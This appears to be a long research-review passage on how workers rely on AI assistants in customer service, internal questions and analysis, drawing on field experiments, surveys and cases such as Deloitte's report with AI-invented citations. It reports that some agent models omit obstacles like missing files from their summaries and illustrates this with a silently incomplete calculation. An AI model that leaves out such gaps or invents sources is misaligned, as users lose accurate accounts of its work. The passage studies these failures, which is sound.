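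The size of the fall in ratings at Taobao is puzzling. The strongest agents' average rating fell from 4.01 to 3.85, a drop of 0.16 points out of five, but the estimated drop is 0.28 when they are compared with the strongest agents in the control group. They used suggestions in only 18% of chats, so if the harm was confined to those chats, ratings in each would have had to drop by about 1.5 points to produce the larger estimate. That estimate also implies that ratings for the strongest agents in the control group rose by about 0.12, if both figures weight agents in the same way, whereas agents selected for unusually high ratings in one month would normally slip a little in the next. The direction of the effect therefore seems more certain than its size, and interruptions probably account for only part of it.

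### Newer assistants

There is less evidence from more recent systems. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report a second experiment at Taobao, with 647 workers in August 2024. A system built around a large language model conducted some of the simpler chats. A worker supervised each of these chats and could take over, and software passed chats to the worker when it detected trouble. Workers therefore relied on the AI by not intervening, whereas agents in the first experiment had to act to use a suggestion.

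Chats became shorter on average and repeat contacts changed little, but ratings fell substantially for chats the AI was allowed to handle. Workers maintained service quality when the AI handed over a problem beyond its ability, but did less well when it handed over a customer who was already upset. In those chats they also sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues found that workers made more effort when they stepped in early. Upset customers are harder to help anyway, so lower effort may explain only part of the difference.

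Pay could also matter. For ordinary chats, workers were paid by the number they handled, plus a bonus for quality. For chats open to the AI, Wang and colleagues describe pay based on the number of chats, whoever handled them. That would give workers little financial reason to watch closely or work hard to rescue a conversation.

Agents' jobs are also changing, which makes the earlier adherence figures a poor guide. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders, and 85% said they were expanding agents' responsibilities as AI reduced customer contacts and shifted work towards higher-value tasks. If AI handles routine refunds, the suggestions that human agents still see will tend to concern harder cases.

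A newer study, *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 support agents saw two suggested replies to a customer and recorded which they preferred, whether they would use it, whether the documents behind it were relevant, and what was missing. Customers expected an answer within hours, so these agents had more time to judge the replies than the agents at Taobao did. Airbnb used records from more than 5,000 cases to retrain the assistant, partly with a form of preference tuning that learns directly from preferred and rejected answers.

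Retraining raised the share of replies that agents judged factually correct and compliant with policy from 85.1% to 88.2%. Agents' use of suggestions rose by 4.5%, so it at least moved in the right direction as the assistant improved.

Zhao and colleagues then varied which preferences they trained the assistant on. Training on all the replies that agents had clearly preferred raised its helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered its score for citing the right documents from 0.123 to 0.109. Training on only the preferred replies that agents had also chosen to use raised helpfulness less, to 0.718, but raised the citation score to 0.137. This is probably because agents who only have to pick the better reply can judge by how it reads, while agents who have to send it to a customer have more reason to check what it is based on. The helpfulness score came partly from a model trained on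 preferences, so it may favour replies that merely look good. Zhao and colleagues also don't report how often agents used wrong replies.

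## How do workers rely on assistants for internal questions and analysis?

Most office work leaves fewer records than a customer service chat. An employee asks an assistant how much parental leave she can take and perhaps books the time off a month later. An analyst pastes an assistant's summary into a slide and rewrites it twice before anyone else sees it. The evidence on this kind of work therefore comes mainly from surveys, experiments with set tasks and occasional public failures.

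### Where an internal answer comes from

A general language model isn't trained on most companies' expenses rules, so an internal assistant has to look them up. The usual method, called retrieval-augmented generation, searches the company's documents for passages that resemble the question and adds the closest matches to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer based on those passages.

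Suppose an employee asks whether she can claim for a taxi from the airport. The shared drive holds a 2023 travel policy, which allows taxis up to £60, and a 2026 policy, which covers only the train unless the flight lands after ten at night. The old policy has a section headed "Taxis from the airport", while the new one uses the term "ground transport". A search that ranks passages by how closely they match the question may well put the old policy first. The assistant then summarises the outdated passage accurately and tells her, clearly and politely, that she can claim up to £60.

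The search can also return the wrong text, such as the German office's notice period for someone who works in Dublin, or a rule without the exception that follows two paragraphs later. If nobody wrote the rule down, the model may answer with what most companies do. These answers read as well as correct ones because the same model writes both.

Quick checks do little to catch an error that comes from an outdated document. If the answer links to its source, the employee can open the 2023 policy and find the same £60 figure there. If she asks "Are you sure?", the assistant will probably repeat an answer that the text in its prompt supports. Tran found that a retrieved sentence containing the right answer fixed most of a model's errors, but a model would presumably use an outdated sentence just as it uses a correct one. To catch the mistake, she has to know that a newer policy exists, and she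 is more likely to learn that from a colleague whose taxi claim was just refused than from either check.

An outdated document can also mislead more people than a forgetful colleague. Someone in finance who misremembers the limit gives the wrong figure to the few people who ask him, while the assistant gives it to everyone whose question leads it to retrieve the 2023 policy. If the employee then checks with a colleague who got the figure from the same assistant, the colleague's agreement is no further evidence that the figure is correct.

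### Asking the assistant instead of a colleague

Employees say they now ask AI many of the questions they once asked each other. MindLounge's *Who do we ask when we can ask AI?* (2026) brings together several surveys. The largest, by the cognitive test company MyIQ, covered more than 22,000 employees in June and July 2026. Of those who used AI regularly, 74% asked a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague, and 59% asked colleagues for a second opinion less often. In October 2026, Clutch, a marketplace for business services, surveyed 669 American workers who used AI regularly. When they had a work question, 45% went to AI first, 16% to a coworker and 9% to a manager.

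Embarrassment is part of the reason workers take questions to AI. MindLounge reports that 76% of Clutch's respondents had asked AI a question at least once because asking a person would have embarrassed them. Usually they wanted to know what a term meant or how to do a task. *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which workers were seventeen times more likely to put an obvious question to an AI agent than to their manager. This can help a new employee who would otherwise have guessed. But if she is too embarrassed to ask a colleague, she is also unlikely to check the answer with one, so a wrong answer may go uncorrected for longer.

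The same respondents seem to trust AI less on matters specific to their employer. In the Clutch survey, 67% trusted a coworker for questions such as who is responsible for what, or why the company does things a certain way. This difference would be a good example of what Lee and See call specificity, if people act on it. The survey doesn't show whether they do, because the 45% who ask AI first may be asking about spreadsheets or about company matters such as sick pay.

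All of these figures are self-reported, and the firms that collected them have something to sell. The figures also conflict. In the Clutch survey, 90% said they collaborated with coworkers at least as much as before AI, which is hard to reconcile with so many questions going to assistants instead. MindLounge found no study that counted emails and conversations inside a company before and after AI arrived. The closest was a 2024 working paper, which found that open-source programmers shifted towards working alone after they got access to Copilot.

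None of these surveys measured whether the answers were right, so they lack even the rough accuracy figures available for customer service. To find out whether employees trust an internal assistant the right amount, researchers would need a sample of real questions, someone in HR or IT to mark each answer against the current rules, and a record of what the employee did next. Some of the academic work is still describing what people do. In *Are Knowledge Workers Too Reliant on Generative AI?*, Liliping, Rinta-Kahila and Karanasios (2026) set out a plan to interview workers and managers about how they rely on these tools and how they guard against relying on them too much.

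### Consultants with and without GPT-4

In May and June 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a large randomised experiment on analysis, giving BCG consultants realistic assignments, some with GPT-4 and some without. *Organization Science* published the results in March 2026, and Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises them. Nobody in the experiment used an untuned GPT-4, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

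The 758 consultants first completed a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The consultants had reason to try hard because full participation counted towards their annual bonus, and the committee that oversees their careers was told who had come in the top 20%.

One group of 385 consultants had a task within GPT-4's abilities. They developed a new shoe for a neglected market, coming up with ideas, names, slogans and customer segments and writing a memo to the boss. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Those who scored in the bottom half at baseline improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%.

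The other 373 consultants had up to an hour for a case beyond GPT-4's abilities, the same clothing-brand problem on which some consultants challenged it. The head of a company called Kleding wanted to know which of its three brands to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders, and wrote a note of 500 to 750 words. To find the right answer, they needed subtle clues from the interviews as well as the spreadsheet. Without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting.

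According to Harvard Business School, GPT-4 handled the surface figures correctly but missed the insight buried in the interviews, and consultants tended to follow it to the wrong conclusion. They hadn't committed to an answer before seeing GPT-4's, so the before-and-after measures used by Schemmer and colleagues can't be calculated. Random assignment still gives a lower limit. If 84.5% of consultants would have been right on their own, then the share of those consultants whom access to GPT-4 led to a wrong answer was at least

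$$\frac{84.5 - 70.6}{84.5} \approx 16\%.$$

For consultants who also had the introduction to prompting, the same calculation gives 29%. The true shares are higher if some consultants got the case right only because they used GPT-4.

Oddly, the introduction was associated with worse results. Perhaps it made people more likely to believe that a well-written prompt had produced a sound answer. But if the 373 consultants were split evenly into three groups of about 124, the gap between 70.6% and 60% is about 1.8 standard errors, which is slightly too small to rule out chance by the usual standard.

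The two tasks also had different measures of success. Graders scored the shoe proposals for creativity, analysis, writing and persuasiveness, so some of the 32% improvement may be polish, which preference tuning rewards and which is much of what a marketing slogan needs. The Kleding case had an answer key. Downes doubts that such a case has a correct answer, and he may be right about a real company, but 84.5% of unaided consultants chose the same one of the three brands, so the case material did favor one answer.

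### A boundary users can't see

Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe AI's abilities as a "jagged technological frontier" because AI can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. Professionals get no obvious signal of which tasks it will fail at. A consultant who had seen GPT-4 produce ten good ideas for a shoe had little reason to suspect that it would get an analysis of three clothing brands wrong.

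Models have improved a lot since 2023, and the best ones can work through a spreadsheet and a set of interviews together and would probably solve the Kleding case. The drop from 84.5% to 70.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often analysts go wrong with AI now. But the improvement doesn't help an analyst tell which tasks the model still can't do, and it may even make this harder to learn. If an assistant fails on one analysis in five, she will see enough failures to form some idea of where they happen, but if it fails on one in a hundred, she could go for months without seeing any, and the remaining failures are likely to be in the work she finds hardest to check.

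Evidence also suggests that people should sometimes defer to AI more than they do. Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, describes research on strategic foresight in which AI did better than people, and combining human and AI judgement was less accurate than using the AI's alone. The human contribution mostly added noise. Consultants working on the Kleding case, however, did best without AI, so general advice to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would be wrong for one of these tasks.

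### Managers' forecasts

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent price chart for the chipmaker Nvidia and privately forecast its share price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the share in small groups and others to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, before everyone made a second forecast.

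Managers who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average and became less accurate, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by about $2.20 and became more accurate. ChatGPT users were also more likely than before to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. The detail and confidence of ChatGPT's replies had impressed many of them.

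The accuracy result depends heavily on how Nvidia's share price happened to move. If it had risen faster, the higher forecasts would have been more accurate. The decimals are also weak evidence, since managers could have copied them from ChatGPT's reply. The version of ChatGPT they used had no live market data, which current assistants can usually look up.

*Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that the optimism was more than bad luck. In the study, language models forecast short-term returns from past returns and price charts. The returns of individual shares tend to reverse, but the models forecast that trends would continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic overall and their ranges too narrow, and changing the prompt did not easily remove the bias. However, the forecasts were more pessimistic when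 the models were given prices instead of returns, which fits the experiment less well because the managers had started from a price chart.

If extrapolation was the cause, ChatGPT gave the managers a second opinion that restated the trend on the chart in more confident language. A colleague might have done the same, but in a group someone else could have said that the price looked too high.

### Advice that would suit any company

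An assistant may recommend the same strategy to very different companies, which a manager could not see from a single answer. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, describes a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona. It gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, a series of business dilemmas with two options each, such as whether to favour long-term or short-term growth, and whether to use technology to replace workers' tasks or to help workers do them. Across 15,000 simulations, the models usually clustered around the same option whatever the details of the company. The preference often survived when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons. ChatGPT sometimes declined to choose and recommended both options.

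In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina, one of the researchers, compares the models to a newly qualified MBA who repeats what is popular. The researchers call such advice "trendslop".

Advice that barely depends on a company's circumstances must be wrong for some companies. Suppose half of firms should automate a task and the other half should keep people doing it with better tools. A model that always recommends better tools would be right only half the time. But each manager sees only the reply about her own company, which mentions its products and competitors and gives reasons that seem to fit. To find the problem, she would have to describe a company in the opposite position and see whether the advice changed.

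The researchers trace the preference to the models' training text, where some business terms have flattering associations and others sound dated. Preference tuning could add to it if raters also like fashionable answers, but this is speculation. The study tested only the models, so it doesn't show how many managers would follow the advice. Experienced managers might immediately recognise that the advice reflects fashion.

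Using an assistant earlier in a decision may change which options a manager considers. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a trial with 305 MBA students in which some used a language model while still defining the problem. AI assistance produced more alternatives but less strategic focus. A manager who carefully checks each option on such a list still relies on the assistant for the choice of options.

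Dirk Lindebaum and other researchers argue that managers who hand over tasks such as generating ideas to AI may fail to build up knowledge of their own organisation, particularly if they use it as a shortcut under time pressure (HR Dive, 2026). In the longer term, this could leave them less able to recognise advice that doesn't fit. The argument is about what might happen and isn't based on a measured loss of skill. The researchers also think managers could use AI to challenge their own assumptions.

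### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers, along with the IT behind it. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* says the "independent assurance review" was published on 4 July 2025. The 237-page review found widespread problems with the system and cost 440,000 Australian dollars (about $290,000).

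Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed problems with the references. According to Accounting Times, he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. Paul Karp of the *Australian Financial Review* broke the story.

Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte's client, show that it received a media enquiry passing on a welfare academic's concerns about a significant number of errors in the report. The enquiry listed works that the report attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford. One was a 2021 book about Centrelink, the country's welfare agency, cited with a publisher and page numbers. On 27 August, the department sent Deloitte a further query from the newspaper about the report's citations of court cases.

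Deloitte then reviewed the report and confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect, and a revised version quietly appeared on the department's website on 3 October (Fortune, 2025). The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that provides OpenAI's models to businesses. Newsday (2025) reports that the errors in the original included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment and references to nonexistent academic papers. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee.

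The firm maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings and recommendations. That may be true if the findings came from examining the welfare system itself. But a reference that can be removed without weakening a conclusion wasn't supporting it, even though readers had taken the reference as a sign that the work was sound. This matters more than usual in an assurance review, because the client is paying for evidence that someone has checked.

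Rudge was well placed to catch the errors because he knew the field and the people in it. Most readers would have had to look up each reference in a library catalogue or legal database. Some civil servants may have assumed that a firm charging A$440,000 had already done this. Nobody has published an account of who at Deloitte accepted the references or what they checked, so we can't tell whether the staff trusted the assistant too much, lacked time, or assumed that a colleague would check. The case also doesn't show that preference tuning caused the assistant to invent references.

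Similar cases followed. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on fabricated research in a million-dollar Deloitte report for a government in Canada. In October 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Western Australia wanted its money back for a university report with fake references and wrong sums. These cases came to light because somebody examined the reports closely, so they don't show how common the problem is.

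### When the assistant does the whole analysis

A reader who knew the subject could spot the invented references. But an AI agent, an assistant that can open files, query databases, run calculations and write up the result, can make mistakes that don't show in the write-up.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI ran these tests itself and did not study analysts, but an analyst could easily run into the same problem.

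Suppose a worker asks an agent what share of customers cancelled last quarter. The company has twelve regions with 1,000 customers each, and each region should have supplied a file. One file is missing because that region's computers failed for a week, which also led 170 of its customers to cancel. In each of the other regions, 50 customers cancelled. The agent adds up the eleven files and reports that 550 of 11,000 customers cancelled, or 5.0%. The true figure is 720 of 12,000, or 6.0%.

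Suppose an analyst asks an agent to total figures from twelve regions, and one region's file is missing. If the agent tells her, she can ask the region for its numbers. Otherwise, she sees a neat table whose rows add up. She can recompute the total and check every number against the files the report used, and still not find the mistake. To find it, she would have to notice that the table has eleven rows instead of the twelve she asked for. That is easy enough in a table of regions, but much harder when the missing item is one of four hundred contracts and the report gives only the most common clauses.

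An agent also makes many small choices that a finished report may not show: which column holds the sale date, whether to count refunds, what to do with duplicate customers. If an analysis involves 40 such choices and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 are right is

$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67.$$

A third of the reports would then contain at least one wrong choice, though not every wrong choice would change the conclusion. An analyst who did the work herself would remember hesitating over the duplicates, but someone who receives only the result doesn't know there was a choice to make. Checking it therefore includes finding out what the choices were.

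Preference tuning may encourage these omissions. A rater who compares two reports and can't see the files may prefer the one that looks complete to the one with an acknowledged gap. Similarly, a hurried rater may prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. OpenAI's result doesn't establish this as the cause. An agent might also leave out an obstacle it got around early on because it wrote its summary many steps later.

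OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so a company can probably reduce them too by telling its agent to list whatever it could not open or finish. A report that lists no obstacles would still be ambiguous, because the agent may have met none or left one out. Suppose the agent runs into an obstacle in 20 of 100 analyses and leaves it out of five reports. Then 85 reports mention no obstacle, and five of those should have. If better instructions cut the omissions from five to one, 81 reports mention no obstacle, and a worker reading them still can't tell which one is incomplete.

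## Which people and working conditions lead to too much or too little reliance?

An analyst who receives a report from an AI agent can check it line by line or forward it unread. Her choice depends partly on personal factors, such as how much she trusts AI, and partly on conditions her employer sets, such as deadlines and pay. Surveys cover many workers but rely on self-reports, while experiments observe what people do, though mostly with puzzles and trivia.

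### How often do workers say they check?

In the largest survey, from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). The survey covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. KPMG paid for part of the study, but the university's researchers ran it independently.

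The 66% sounds worse than it is. The survey asked how often people had done this, and the figure includes the 24% who answered "rarely". A further 42% said at least sometimes, and 34% said never. Even a careful worker would probably fall into the 66%. Suppose she checks 95% of the answers she uses and skips the rest at random. After 50 answers, the chance that she has used at least one without checking is

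$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

When asked about their usual habits, however, about half of employees on average said they regularly engaged critically with AI, for example by verifying its output before using it.

University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI China snapshot* (2025) found that 78% of workers had skipped checking AI output at least once, compared with 51% in the *Trust, attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot* (2025). Chinese workers may check less, use AI more often and so have more chances to skip a check, or be more willing to admit it. Frequency seems to matter, because careless use did not differ between industries once Gillespie and colleagues accounted for how often people used AI.

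Most of the newer surveys come from companies with products to sell. For its *AI Oversight Gap Report*, Resume Now, which sells a CV builder, surveyed 1,012 employed American adults in December 2025. Forty percent said they reviewed AI output every time, and 25% said most of the time. The headline figure of 35% who "rarely or only occasionally" review it combines 18% who usually trust it as it is with 17% who review it when something seems off. Waiting until something seems off works only if errors are noticeable, and preference tuning can make them look normal. The percentages are hard to interpret because the report doesn't say whether the 59% of respondents who had not used AI for work answered this question.

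Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI, But Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) describes a survey of over 400 engineering professionals and students by Omni Calculator, an online calculator website. Nearly nine in ten said they verified results before relying on them. Engineering mistakes can injure people, so respondents have good reason to check, but they may also overstate how often they do.

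Other surveys ask about attitudes, which are weaker evidence of behaviour. HCAMag's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* reports a Connext Global survey in which 17% of 1,000 American AI users said AI could run with minimal human involvement. WalkMe, which sells software that helps companies adopt AI, surveyed 2,037 American workers in 2026. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 90% of them felt confident using AI, though only 24.6% said it worked on the first try. Lichtenberg treats the gap as overconfidence, but a worker who expects to correct the first attempt can reasonably feel confident about the result.

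Whether software engineers rely too much or too little on AI depends on what counts as reliance. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 119 practitioners in 17 countries whether they would be comfortable using AI-generated code in live software without human review. Most said no, but about half said they often turned to AI before documentation or colleagues. Senior engineers reported this less than junior and mid-level ones. An engineer may therefore inspect every line of code but accept the assistant's advice on which approach to take, which could be the more serious mistake. The survey was exploratory and doesn't represent the profession as a whole.

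All of these figures may understate careless use, since people like to appear diligent. Gillespie and colleagues make this point about their own survey, even though it was anonymous. People who report checking an answer may also have checked it poorly. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment used all their time on the tuned model's answers and still accepted most of the wrong ones.

### Puzzles with a secretly unreliable chatbot

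Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured reliance directly by secretly controlling whether an AI gave participants the right answer. Their three experiments and a small online replication involved 1,372 people. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

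Some participants had a chatbot built on GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Because the researchers chose the answers, the experiments show how people respond to confident advice but not how preference tuning affects a model.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people. Those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct, a rise of 25 points, and 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong, a fall of about 14 points (15 in the paper's summary). People with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Average confidence rose from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers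 were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person stays in charge of the reasoning. They count a case as surrender if someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, which probably counts too many cases. The wrong answer was the intuitive one, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. Others may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

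Shaw and Nave also say that surrender isn't inherently irrational, because deferring to a more accurate system may be the best policy. Their own results support this. Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, participants averaged about 51%, compared with 45.8% alone. If people behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's accuracy $p$, it would help them whenever

$$71.0\,p + 31.5\,(1-p) > 45.8,$$

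which means whenever it was right more than 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 69%. Someone who consulted it on every puzzle and copied the answer would score 95%. Under-reliance would then cost more than over-reliance, because most of the lost points would come from people who had good advice available and didn't use it.

### Deadlines, pay and feedback

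The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time. The third paid some of its 450 participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were correct. In both experiments, everyone had the chatbot for all but one randomly placed puzzle, which measured how well they did alone.

| Condition | Right without the chatbot | Right when it was correct | Right when it was wrong |
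|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

(In the top two rows, the last two columns cover only people who opened the chatbot at least twice, so their figures are more extreme.)

The deadline made people less accurate in every column, but they didn't consult the chatbot more often (50% of puzzles, compared with 54% without a deadline), and they followed wrong advice about as often (72% and 75%). They seem to have had more trouble finding the right answer than doubting the wrong one. Across all three experiments, when the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it rejected its answer and found the right one 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. Under the deadline, these figures were 6% and 14%. Similarly,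 a support agent with three customers waiting may sense that a draft is wrong but not have time to work out what the policy says.

When the chatbot was correct, its frequent users got 71.3% right in 30 seconds, far more than people managed alone with no time limit. A rushed worker therefore has more to gain from a usually reliable assistant, but less chance of correcting its mistakes.

Surveys link pressure to carelessness more directly. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between strain at work and careless use of AI, which accounts for about 10% of the variation. Strain may lead people to skip checks, but fixing the resulting mistakes could also cause strain. Survey answers alone can't show which causes which, especially since agents' reports of how busy they were at Taobao conflicted with the logs.

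In the third experiment, each right answer earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery. With pay and feedback, people rejected 42% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20% without them. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had become more selective rather than more suspicious of all advice. They still accepted 58% of the wrong advice.

Much of the improvement came from participants solving the puzzles better themselves. Without the chatbot, accuracy was 64.2% for participants with pay and feedback and 42.4% for the others. A chatbot that was wrong half the time didn't help the motivated participants on average, who scored 63.3% with it, but it raised the others' accuracy to 49.6%. An unreliable assistant may therefore seem more useful to staff who have little reason to try.

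The experiment can't show whether pay or feedback mattered more, because participants received both or neither. Few offices provide either in this form. Workers often never learn whether an answer was right, as in the earlier examples of refunds and leave entitlements, and bonuses at the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied rewarded speed as well as resolving the customer's problem.

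### Trust, confidence and reasoning ability

Shaw and Nave's participants varied considerably in how easily wrong AI advice misled them. In the first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, roughly equivalent to going from following 80% of wrong answers to following 93%. People who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers, but not in the second experiment. In the combined data, people who enjoy effortful thinking also resisted wrong advice better. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) concludes that an organisation is most exposed if its keenest AI users are also its least critical ones.

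These are correlations, and participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting the chatbot because they had just relied on it six times. People who reported high trust also gained more when the chatbot was right, so their trust becomes over-reliance only when the assistant is less accurate than they think.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about how they had used AI in their jobs. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more.

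The task could explain both workers' confidence in AI and how little they think, so the link between the two doesn't show that confidence makes people stop thinking. A worker who asks an assistant to shorten a routine email has good reason to be confident in it and little to think about. If she asks it to interpret a contract, she may be less confident and think harder, which would be good calibration. The link with self-confidence has a practical explanation, since someone who knows how to do the task also knows which parts of an answer to check. This suggests that the employees who most need to question an answer about sick pay are often the least able to. The survey relied on workers' own accounts of their thinking, so it doesn't show whether those who reported more thinking caught more errors.

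Knowing about AI may help too. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, AI literacy was the strongest predictor of both critical engagement with AI and using it at all. Trained staff might therefore check a larger share of AI answers, but use so many more that the number of unchecked answers still rises.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A worker can also decline to answer. An internal support adviser who isn't sure about a tax rule can tell the employee that she'll ask the finance team, but she may be less likely to do so once she has seen an AI answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people.

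Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could see answers from the AI model Step 3.5 Flash, which were almost always wrong. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people with it declined 6% and 3%. When no money was at stake, AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. AI also raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

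Some participants then earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They requested AI answers slightly less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4) and got more questions right (17% instead of 10%), but still declined only 2% of questions. Reminding people of the stakes before every question raised the share declined to 8%, compared with 41% among people who had the same stakes and reminders but no AI.

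With these payments, answering makes sense for anyone who thinks they are more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with AI and money at stake were 74% confident on average, so answering was reasonable given their beliefs, and their mistake was believing the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result can't reflect sensible delegation, because the AI was almost always wrong. But participants had no reliable way of knowing that, and they may have had good experiences with chatbots on film trivia. The three newer models the researchers tried, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The experiments show how much it harms people to trust an assistant on questions it gets wrong, but not that trusting it was unreasonable, or that office workers would lose as much with an assistant that is usually right.

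The last experiment applies more directly to office software because the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a suggested reply does in a support agent's window. When no money was at stake, people declined to answer only 1% of questions, compared with 35% without AI. Removing the step of asking for help therefore did not restore their caution.

### Less effort with a better assistant

A more reliable assistant can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs. He gave some of them recommendations from an algorithm whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on each CV, followed its recommendations more readily and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, so experienced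 workers may not keep applying their expertise.

A more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions if its reviewers become less careful. Suppose that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. An algorithm that is 75% accurate makes 25 errors in 100 cases, and if an alert reviewer corrects 60% of them, 10 remain. An algorithm that is 85% accurate makes 15 errors, but if its reviewer has relaxed and corrects 20% of them, 12 remain.

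This can't continue indefinitely, because at 97% accuracy only three errors in every hundred remain even if the reviewer corrects none. The experiment used a system that predates current language models, which are accurate enough on many routine tasks that users benefit overall even if they barely check the output. But nearly all of the remaining errors would then reach the customer or client, including any unusually expensive ones.

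Lower effort may also be a sensible response to the worker's own incentives. Suppose checking a reply takes two minutes and catches any error, and each missed error later takes up 40 minutes of the worker's time. If 15% of replies are wrong, a check saves her 6 minutes on average. If 3% are wrong, it saves 1.2 minutes, less than the two minutes it takes. The company may still benefit from the check, because it also bears the cost of the wrong refund and the lost customer. Telling her to be more careful would mean asking her to lose time on the company's behalf, unless her targets allow for it.

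### Hiding AI use from managers

Workers also face pressure from colleagues and managers, both to use AI and to hide that they use it. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 48% worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI at work. Yet 57% had avoided revealing that they used it or had presented its output as their own, again counting those who had done so rarely. In Resume Now's survey, 25% had used AI openly with their team and 15% had used it without telling their manager, so the second group made up more than a third of users. Concealment may be declining. Lichtenberg reports that the share of workers who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026.

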